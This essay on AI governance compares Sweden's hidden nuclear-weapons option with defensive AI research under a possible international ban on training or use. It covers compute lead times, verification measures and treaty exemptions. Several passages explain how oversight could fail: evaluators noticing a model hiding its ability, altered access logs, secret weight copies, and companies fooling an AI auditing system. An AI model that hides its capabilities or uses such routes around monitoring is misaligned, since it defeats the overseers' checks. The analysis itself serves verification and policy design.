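Sweden's research supplied very little of what the country lacked for a nuclear weapon. FOA worked with grams of plutonium, but Sweden had no plant to separate it in kilograms, and another decade of physics research would not have brought that plant any closer.

An AI laboratory that holds the weights of the model it tests already has the finished product, as if Sweden had studied enemy warheads by keeping a working one at Ursvik. Under a ban on hacking, the weights of a model that hacks well are the hardest thing to get, and anyone who has them needs little else to start hacking. Outside testers can mostly use a model but don't hold its weights, so they are closer to FOA's position, with skilled people and good records but no supply of their own.

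A training ban would forbid building future models, so having a current one is not enough to preserve a hidden option. A group could use its current model to do forbidden research, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) estimates that under most plausible rules this would require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Defensive research might leave a group with the weights, but it doesn't have to leave the group with unmonitored chips.

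AI resembles Sweden's case less than this suggests, because knowledge can replace compute, while no improvement in Swedish physics could have replaced a reprocessing plant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. One invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut it by a factor of about seven. Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on compute alone would not pause progress, since it would continue through better data and algorithms.

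A team that looks for software flaws or tests safeguards learns little that would make training cheaper. A team that develops safer training methods may well learn such things, because it experiments with the same process, and some of its results would let it train with fewer chips. Defensive research could therefore preserve a hidden option under a use ban for anyone who has the weights, but not for testers who only have access to the model. Under a training ban, mainly research on training methods could do so.

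### How long it stays valuable

An AI laboratory could seemingly preserve its option by storing model weights, which do not decay and can be copied at almost no cost. Swedish nuclear knowledge faded much faster because it depended on scientists who moved to other work.

However, a model's value depends on which models others have. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and models with public weights trail the leading closed ones at hacking by about half a year. If a laboratory locked away a leading model today, freely downloadable models would, at that pace, match it within about a year. The laboratory's stock of software flaws would shrink as defenders repaired them, and its staff would be experienced with a model nobody used any more. To illustrate how fast advantages could erode, OpenAI's *International Security* describes a scenario in which military science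 advances by a century every decade, so that new submarines would be decades out of date before they all entered service.

All of this assumes that developers keep training better models. A training ban would end that race, and existing models and knowledge would go out of date much more slowly. The best model on the day the ban began would still be the best three years later. If the ban also stopped work on algorithms, the staff of the organisation that owned that model would still know the newest methods. The ban would therefore preserve the value of the models and knowledge each organisation had when it began.

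A hidden option might even become more valuable during a pause. In Gan's model, two rival countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and the weaker one starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes longer than six months because the weaker country has mostly been learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn from it as the gap closes. Meanwhile, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. If the weaker country cheats after complying for one year, it needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.7.

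Gan took the inputs from a scenario, so the figures in months are illustrative, but the mechanism is sound as long as the countries keep buying chips. Companies would keep buying AI chips to serve customers, and the same chips could train a forbidden model. Swedish planners lacked this advantage because their civilian nuclear programme moved away from what a bomb required.

A stored capability therefore becomes outdated quickly if a ban covers only use and lets training continue. Under a training ban, it becomes outdated slowly, and the compute available to exploit it keeps growing.

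### The length of the remaining step

Stimson's summary of Cole quotes an analyst who says the critical question about "virtual" nuclear powers is "not whether" they could build weapons but "how quickly". For AI, the time a training run takes gives a rough answer. It equals the number of operations divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip.

Suppose each chip sustains 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, training a new leading model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and modifying an existing model takes 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousandth as many. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to divide. The table adds the 10<sup>24</sup> limit from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its last column shows the largest group of chips their draft would allow outside monitored buildings, the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about 500,000 dollars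 in 2025.

| Job | Operations | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new leading model | 10<sup>26</sup> (assumed) | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years | 198 years |
| Train at the draft's limit | 10<sup>24</sup> | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 2 years |
| Modify a model already held | 10<sup>23</sup> (assumed) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 72 days |

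Under a training ban, control of compute is a strong barrier to a group that starts from nothing, much as the lack of a reprocessing plant was a barrier to a Swedish bomb. With 1,000 chips, worth some 30 million dollars at that price, the group would need more than three years for one training run. In that time a chip might fail, an employee might talk or someone might notice the electricity bill. For such a project, 100 chips would be far too few.

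The same barrier hardly matters to a group that already has the weights. It could modify the model in little more than a day on 1,000 chips, or in ten weeks on 16 chips if the model fitted into their memory. This would not produce a new generation of model, and a thousandth of the original compute may not add much ability. But if the model is already capable, the group may only need to change which requests it will carry out, or train it further on one task. A government has to control the weights to stop this, because the amount of compute is too small to police.

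Under a use ban, the remaining step may take no compute. An organisation that uses a model to find flaws in its own software can use the same model to find flaws in somebody else's. Besides a working attack, a campaign takes targets, intelligence and people willing to break the law. These requirements would slow a company that had never done such things, but would hardly slow a state that already had an intelligence service.

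The step is longer under a training ban, but still much shorter than Sweden's. Finke reports that the fastest builders so far finished a leading data centre in about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. Adding the 116-day run on 10,000 chips gives about eight to sixteen months, and 10,000 chips would need only a small part of a gigawatt. Swedish planners in 1965 expected theirs to take five and a half years. A government would still have to obtain the chips, and outsiders could stop it from doing so. Scher and colleagues think that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

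If a training ban counted only chips, the remaining step would get shorter each year as compute requirements fell. If the threefold annual improvement continued for four years, a model that had needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 81 times fewer, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The run on 1,000 chips would shrink from 3.2 years to about two weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well, though they call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

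### What outsiders can see

American inspectors in Sweden counted plutonium but had no right to read the letters that contained evidence of the research's purpose. Some writers think AI will be even harder to inspect. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), civilian and military AI research are completely inseparable and outsiders cannot observe software, so banning only one of them would be meaningless. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises a milder version of this worry, that in the long term, checking that a country was not developing technologies that threatened its rivals' nuclear deterrents would mean monitoring its entire research system.

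Some evidence of AI research is observable, and large training runs would be risky to hide. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could oblige their owners to hand over usage records. Scher and colleagues add that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict, which makes interviews and whistleblowers practical.

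Model weights are much harder to account for than nuclear material. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as detecting in time that a state has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. Accounting can reveal diverted plutonium because it is missing from somewhere. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance, even though a single copy is a significant quantity.

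Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify a ban on training new models than a ban on using existing ones for dangerous work. Training is visible, whereas dangerous use looks, on the chips, much like any other long session of an AI agent reading and testing code.

Closer inspection has its own risks. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, given that inspectors might also spy, rather than by scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Daley expects the same tradeoff for AI, where every additional assurance may expose something valuable.

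But a ban can work even if some doubt remains. In Gan's worked example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and the race resumes. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32. A one-in-three chance of discovery would remove the incentive to cheat, although a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. The payoffs are invented, and a small change in them would move the threshold.

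Inspectors have to reach that chance of discovery before the cheating country catches up, so they must work faster as the catch-up time shrinks. With Gan's figures, after about nineteen months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country would gain from the agreement. The threat of discovery is weakest late in a pause, when the hidden option is worth most.

Outsiders can therefore detect a large training run if an agreement gives them access, but they cannot detect a copied model or what a small team has learned. Under a ban on use, they will often know that the option exists, as it is publicly known that Anthropic has a model that can hack. They cannot know what the owner intends to do with it. Since defence is a true and sufficient explanation for having the model, the option is deniable in the way Sweden's was.

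### Who the argument describes

Outside testers are the weakest suspects, since they usually have neither the weights of the best models nor thousands of spare chips.

A developer that finds flaws under a use ban comes much closer to having a hidden option. It has the weights, the compute and a legitimate reason to let the model attack software every day. But "preserve" is the wrong word, because Anthropic would have its model's hacking skill even without Project Glasswing. Defence gives the company a good reason to keep the capability and practise with it.

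The closest match to FOA would be a large developer under a training ban that allowed safety research. It could keep its chips running for customers and its latest weights available for study. Its best researchers would stay together, paid to work on alignment, and some would learn how to train models more cheaply. Nobody in the company would need a secret plan. If the ban collapsed, or if the government wanted to leave it, the company could resume training in weeks. Its lead time would be far shorter than Sweden's was, mainly because its civilian business would supply the equivalent of the plant that Sweden's civilian programme never built.

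Even then, safety research would be only part of the reason the option survived. A company that did no safety research would still keep its chips and weights, and would lose mainly its people. Losing them could matter, because scattered teams take time to reassemble, but data centres would do more than safety research to preserve the option.

### What suspicion would cost

Many specialists think that safety research makes a pause safer and should be part of the agreement. The best-known such plan is Plan A, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Semafor reported that it calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in leading AI research. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, research on aligning and controlling AI would continue during the pause.

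Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe during a three-year pause would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent if the weaker country matched the leader's safety research and each could check that the other was doing it. Applying the same proportional cut to the worked example makes cooperation worth more, so the agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19. But Gan's model assumes that safety research doesn't help a cheat catch up faster, which is the point in dispute. The result is convincing for research on how to detect deception or contain a model, and less so for research that also makes training cheaper.

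Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for a deal between the two countries to share research openly, because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If both sides can read each other's results, neither can use the research to gain a private lead, and each can see what the other's safety teams are doing. Anthropic's publication of the attack on HAWK had a similar effect, since it removed most of the attack's value to a criminal.

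The drawback is that a secret project can read the results too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, accepts some risk of this kind. It argues that secret projects are a smaller danger than the collapse of the deal, and that transparency would help governments write more precise safety rules. If that is right, a government that treated every safety laboratory as a cover would risk the agreement to guard against the smaller danger. The judgement is hard to test because no such deal exists. It is also less reassuring about algorithms than about software flaws, because defenders can fix a flaw once they have read about it, but nobody can undo the discovery of a cheaper way to train AI.

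Suspicion would also fall on the wrong laboratories, those that register and publish their work, because inspectors would have nothing to question at those that hide it. If declaring a project brought delays and accusations, careful researchers would leave the field first. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing capabilities with both good and bad uses could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research, and that too much secrecy obstructs independent safety work. It recommends aiming controls at dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of whole fields.

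Delaying safety work also carries risks. In a work that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord concludes from the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a developer that left safety work until the end would have very little time for it. A ban that frightened researchers away from dangerous models would have the same effect as delaying the work.

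Enforcing a ban may also depend on the work the ban would discourage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of an agreement under which new models must score below a set level on tests of their ability to do AI research. Enforcing that agreement would require people who can write the tests, draw out each model's full ability and notice when a model is hiding it. Dangerous-capability evaluators have these skills, so a government that regarded them as suspects would have trouble enforcing the rule.

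These are good reasons not to judge a project by its subject, but weaker reasons to let every defensive laboratory keep its own copy of a dangerous model. Most red teaming, evaluation and security work can continue when the weights stay with the developer, and testers who publish their findings lose nothing by not having them. The hard cases are researchers who must change a model to study it and those whose safety methods also make training cheaper, because the more useful their research is, the more valuable the option becomes. Even the Swedish government could not separate useful protection research from the weapons option by asking what FOA's scientists intended.

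## How a ban can allow defensive research

A ban can exempt defensive research without relying on what scientists intend. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons but let countries study how to defend against them. The main test under the Biological Weapons Convention is whether the work has a protective justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how much of a dangerous substance a country may hold and where it may make it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not a useful model because it has no rule on research.

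### A rule about purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The first part of Article I, in the text printed by National Academies Press, forbids countries from developing, making, stockpiling or keeping germs and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have "no justification" for disease prevention, protection or another peaceful purpose. The second part forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and has no exception for protection.

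The Biological Weapons Convention's test of "justification" is stricter than the Swedish phrase "aimed directly". A government has to be able to explain why its defence needs a particular germ in a particular amount, whatever its scientists intended. But the convention has no inspectors to demand that explanation. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they began working towards a binding system of checks.

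#### The American projects of 2001

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The Pentagon had built a small plant to make harmless stand-ins for anthrax, and planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet biological bomblet. The legal arguments for and against each project were different.

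The anthrax plan was the easier one to defend. The first part of Article I allows dangerous germs for protective purposes, and officials wanted to know whether the vaccine given to American soldiers would work against the Russian strain. MDWiki's *Project Jefferson* reports that Pentagon lawyers found the work consistent with the convention. Even the critics were cautious. In November 2002 nine organisations circulated a draft code of conduct, reprinted with comments in Rosenberg's *Defending Against Biodefence* (2003). The code calls creating new germs to assess a threat incompatible with the "spirit and intent" of the convention, which is a weaker charge than breaking it. It also defines new germs as ones that did not exist before, so its objection may not apply to this strain, which the Russians had already made.

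The bomblets were harder to defend. CIA lawyers held that they were legal, and officials said they had no fuses and so were not working weapons. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons, answered that the second part of Article I has no exemption for protection. On this view, "designed" describes the object and not its builder's plans, because a state at war might use a weapon it had built for another reason.

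Rosenberg's reading fits the text better. Under it, the words "for hostile purposes" still separate a bomb from a medical sprayer. The missing fuse is a weak defence because the ban also covers equipment. One could reply that a copy with a harmless filling, built only to measure a threat, is not meant for hostile use. No outside body settled the matter. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* found that other governments said little despite doubts about the projects' legality. Rosenberg reports that American allies were privately angry, but that sympathy after the attacks of 11 September overshadowed their anger.

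Rosenberg also doubted that the bomblet tests would help defenders, who ought to assume the worst about such a weapon anyway. This suggests a practical test for applying a purpose rule, which is to ask what defensive decision the result could change. The anthrax experiment passes that test because a poor result would have been a reason to improve the vaccine, while the case for the bomblet tests is weaker.

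The American programme also had a gap like the one between FOA and the Supreme Commander. According to Rosenberg, the United States left the questionable projects out of its annual declarations, apparently because it assumed that only the Defense Department's official biodefence programme counted. Rosenberg also quotes a report of a 2000 meeting of American and British defence officials on non-lethal weapons. The report recommended that where a treaty stopped the Defense Department from pursuing a promising technology, the department should make an arrangement with the Justice or Energy Department. The terms of an exemption therefore have to bind the whole state, not just one agency.

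The secrecy also made inspection less likely. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol that would have added checks to the convention. Two weeks earlier its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, had admitted to a House subcommittee that several agencies did biological work whose purpose was ambiguous, and that they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures to protect that work. The Times reported at the time that signing would have obliged the United States to reveal whether and where it did defensive germ research. The government had other objections to the protocol, so the projects may not have been the deciding factor. But the exemption for protective work had given some agencies a reason to oppose the inspections that would have made the exemption credible.

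### A rule about quantity and place

Chemical weapons negotiators kept the purpose test and added numbers. The strictest limits apply to "Schedule 1" chemicals, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes as posing a high risk to the convention's purpose and having few commercial uses. Nerve agents are the best-known examples. The treaty text, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a country to have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities it can justify. It also sets these limits:

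| What the treaty limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| National stock of all Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes | 1 tonne at any time |
| Amount a country may acquire in a year | 1 tonne |
| Main production site | One small-scale facility, with no reaction vessel above 100 litres |
| Second site for protective work | One facility, up to 10 kilograms a year |
| Laboratories that need not declare their work | Under 100 grams a year each, and never for protective purposes |

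Protective research is regulated more strictly than medical research, evidently because the drafters thought it needed closer watching. A university laboratory can make a few grams for a medical study without telling the inspectors, but a defence laboratory has to work at one of the two approved facilities however little it makes.

The limit on vessels is as important as the limit on stocks. The treaty also bars the main facility from having production lines set up for continuous operation. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would therefore need to build a larger plant, which takes time, rather than just change the orders at its permitted laboratory. The rule directly lengthens the lead time, which neither the Swedish government's directives nor Article I of the biological convention did.

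Countries have to describe a new facility to the treaty's inspectors at least 180 days before it starts work. Every year they report what it made and used, and for what purpose, and declare in advance what they expect to make. Inspectors visit and install instruments. At the smaller protective facility they also check that the quantities are consistent with the declared need, so someone outside the government reviews the justification. The *Declarations Handbook* (2022), published by the treaty's inspection body, the OPCW, also has a section on declaring national protective programmes.

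However, numerical limits and lists go out of date. According to the handbook, members first amended the treaty's list of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. A fixed compute limit in an AI agreement would go out of date much sooner, because the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year.

### The Swedish studies under each rule

In 1960 AB Atomenergi sent FOA plans for making weapons-grade plutonium, with cost estimates and a site for the factory. If parliament had adopted a nuclear version of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, lawyers would first have argued over whether a report on paper counts as "developing" a weapon. If it did, FOA would have had trouble justifying the cost figures, since no defensive decision depended on them. The rule would then have prohibited at least the economic half of the studies, though it could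 have been enforced only if someone outside had read them.

A copy of the chemical rule would have missed FOA's reports, because FOA used no plutonium for them. FOA's laboratory at Ursvik, with about 600 grams of plutonium in stock, could have been the declared facility. Inspectors would have learned of a reprocessing plant only 180 days before it opened, after years of construction. The one-tonne ceiling would also have been too high, since a tonne of plutonium would make more than 160 bombs at FOA's 6 kilograms each.

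The government's 1960 directive was the only one of these rules that plainly covered the information in the reports. It failed because it bound only FOA and nobody outside the government could check it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways of checking limits on AI research. In one stronger method, laboratories register their research plans and a reviewer examines them before work starts. Such a reviewer would have seen FOA's order of September 1959, with its request for costs and for Swedish materials, before AB Atomenergi calculated anything. The review would have caught the studies if FOA had submitted the order and the reviewer had not answered to a government that wanted the option kept open.

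### The state of international AI rules

There appears to be no binding international limit on AI development to which such an exemption could apply. The European Union's AI Act binds companies in its member states, but it is not an agreement between rival powers and does not cap how capable a model may be.

In late September 2026 governments were still discussing whether to start. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves numerical limits to later agreements. Countries dealt with damage to the ozone layer this way, first with the Vienna Convention and then with the Montreal Protocol. So even if governments adopted Singapore's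 proposal, the first text might contain no limits.

Aguirre (2026) wrote *Statement* the same week for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk. It welcomed calls by leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. A week earlier, Koh and Walton (2026) had argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from company leaders demanded urgent legal work between countries. All three called for rules that did not exist.

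Researchers have been drafting such rules since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even after a severe warning, such as a terrorist attack using AI, states might cooperate only if they could check on each other. An exemption that nobody can check would therefore threaten the whole agreement.

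### What the drafts exempt

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, but they wrote it out article by article, so its exemptions are easy to examine. Two of its rules matter most for defensive research.

An international technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, as it could for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Under the body's supervision, an exempt project could exceed the ban's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The draft's definitions do not include "safety evaluation", so a developer could argue that it had to train a larger model to evaluate it. The check on this is political, since the body's director-general would decide which activities were safe, and the United States and China could each veto the decision.

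This resembles the Swedish committee's 1959 proposal to let the government settle doubtful cases, except that the judges would be rivals. Neither could secretly approve its own exception, but either could block the other's honest safety work out of suspicion or to gain an advantage.

The draft's second rule restricts research that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose models towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to train them, whatever the researchers' motives. Thorsson proposed a similar restriction in 1958, which would have ruled out research aimed "directly or indirectly" at a bomb. The technical body would divide the restricted work into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

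An effect rule handles the hardest case, a safety method that makes training much cheaper, better than a purpose rule does, because it restricts the method no matter who invents it. But it would also heavily restrict safety researchers. Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, developers could use only training methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before training began. A researcher with a new and safer way to train models could try it only on small ones until the technical body approved it.

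### What inspectors could count

Chemical inspectors can check whether a laboratory is staying within an exemption because they can weigh what it makes. AI research could be measured in several ways, but each leaves something out.

| What to count | How a limit could work | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10<sup>24</sup> operations for new training and 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of older models, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Small experiments that find better methods |
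| Declared sites | A register of every group of chips larger than 16 H100s, updated every 90 days, as in the same draft | Smaller groups of chips, and hidden sites |
| Copies of weights | A fixed number of copies at named sites | A secret copy, and models whose weights are already public |
| Access logs | A record of each use of a model with its safeguards off, and of the target | Use of a copy outside the logged system, or a log that its keeper has altered |
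| Staff | Interviews, auditors and records of where researchers work | What people already know, and research done by AI |

Compute is the easiest to count. The draft set a lower compute limit for further training of older models for practical reasons. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main threshold by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody could stop people from running those models, but inspectors might stop large modifications. Still, the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would reach the lower limit in about ten weeks.

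Discovering better methods takes far less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in total, which is too little to detect reliably with any known technique. Sixteen chips could do that much work in about 18 hours. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory would have to test a discovery at a larger and more visible scale before relying on it. Counting compute is therefore a good check on the use of new methods but not on their discovery.

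Declared sites are the closest match to the chemical rule. The draft requires the technical body's approval and 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. In future, governments might use features built into the chips to check how they are used. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an agreement in which countries add such verification features to many of their data-centre chips. The chips would not enforce the rules. If a country broke the rules or stopped proving its compliance, the others would retaliate, and their retaliation would probably include ending their own compliance. That threat is serious, but carrying it out would also end the ban.

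A limit on copies of weights would have to be stricter than any chemical ceiling, because one copy is enough for misuse. For most defensive work, the limit outside the developer's sites should be zero. Researchers who need to alter a strong model could do it at a declared site, where the operator could record the altered versions and delete them when the project ended.

Counting staff looks more promising. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. That is few enough to interview regularly. Counting staff will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because models are easier to copy and hide than scientists. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that closely monitoring AI systems that do research raises fewer legal and moral objections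 than monitoring people.

Determined states could defeat much of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opponent that might spend billions of dollars on a secret project and billions more on deceiving inspectors. Such a state would have little need for a defensive exemption because it could hide its work. Counting is more useful at declared laboratories, where it makes the gradual build-up of a forbidden capability harder to pass off as safety research.

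### Other safeguards and what they cost

#### Who does the testing

International teams could test models, so that no country's defensive programme gained the knowledge alone. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's officials would run the evaluations at its facilities or at monitored sites. The body could also ask for the trained model itself, which would add another holder of the weights for thieves to target. Under the draft, countries would not gain access to models they had not trained unless the owner agreed. But another article of the draft promises the United States and China everything the body receives that is relevant to compliance. The drafters would have to make clear that this does not include models.

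Surprise inspections have a similar weakness. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse such an inspection, but no country has ever demanded one.

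Governments could use trials to learn what joint testing would expose before they relied on it. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, proposed voluntary trials of transparency measures at biodefence laboratories after the American projects came to light. Britain and the United States could run similar trials at their AI testing institutes by inviting foreign observers to watch an evaluation of an older model whose secrets no longer matter much.

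A simpler measure is to keep testers separate from developers, with access to a model but not to its weights, which appears to be AISI's current arrangement. The developer can end that access, so a ban could oblige developers to grant it and place auditors inside the companies. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every power plant since 1978. Auditors would see valuable secrets, and after years in the same building they might come to share the company's view of what counts as safety work.

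#### Expiry dates

Finke considers a fixed time limit on the whole agreement, after which members would meet and vote on an extension. The end date would be clear, and there are precedents. But developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race, and companies would know when to lobby. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Four months is also the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built so far.

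It would be safer to put the expiry date on the exemption than on the ban. Sweden's ban on technical and economic information needed renewal and lapsed once the government stopped repeating it, while FOA's research continued. If permission for each defensive project ended after a year unless a reviewer renewed it, the work would stop by default. Laboratories would spend more time on paperwork, and a slow reviewer could interrupt useful experiments, so short extensions would probably be necessary.

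#### Publication and later disclosure

Publication can remove the private advantage that defensive work creates. Under the draft code for biodefence, governments should reveal the types and locations of their defensive work, though the results may sometimes have to stay confidential. The same approach suits AI research well, since a laboratory could publish a list of its projects, with their aims and the models they use, and withhold a method that would help an attacker. Publishing a cheaper way to train dangerous models would be a mistake, and the draft by Scher and colleagues bans the publication of prohibited research.

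When only some research is published, outsiders cannot judge the most sensitive projects. Even a list of titles can mislead them, since FOA could truthfully have listed "properties of plutonium". Reviewers would therefore need access to the orders, budgets and internal reports behind the list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system could search a company's code and documents for violations and report only those, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had shown the system everything and had not fooled it.

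Sweden disclosed its past nuclear research when it attached Jonter's history to its declaration under the Additional Protocol. Disclosure this late is the least politically difficult option because the officials involved have usually retired. It cannot stop a breach, but officials who expect historians to read their letters may write fewer orders like FOA's of 1959. It also depends on surviving records, and AI projects can create and delete records quickly. A ban could require laboratories to preserve research plans, access logs and evaluation results, and to give a sealed copy to an outside archive when each project starts. The archive would be worth stealing, so it should hold descriptions of dangerous models but not the models themselves.
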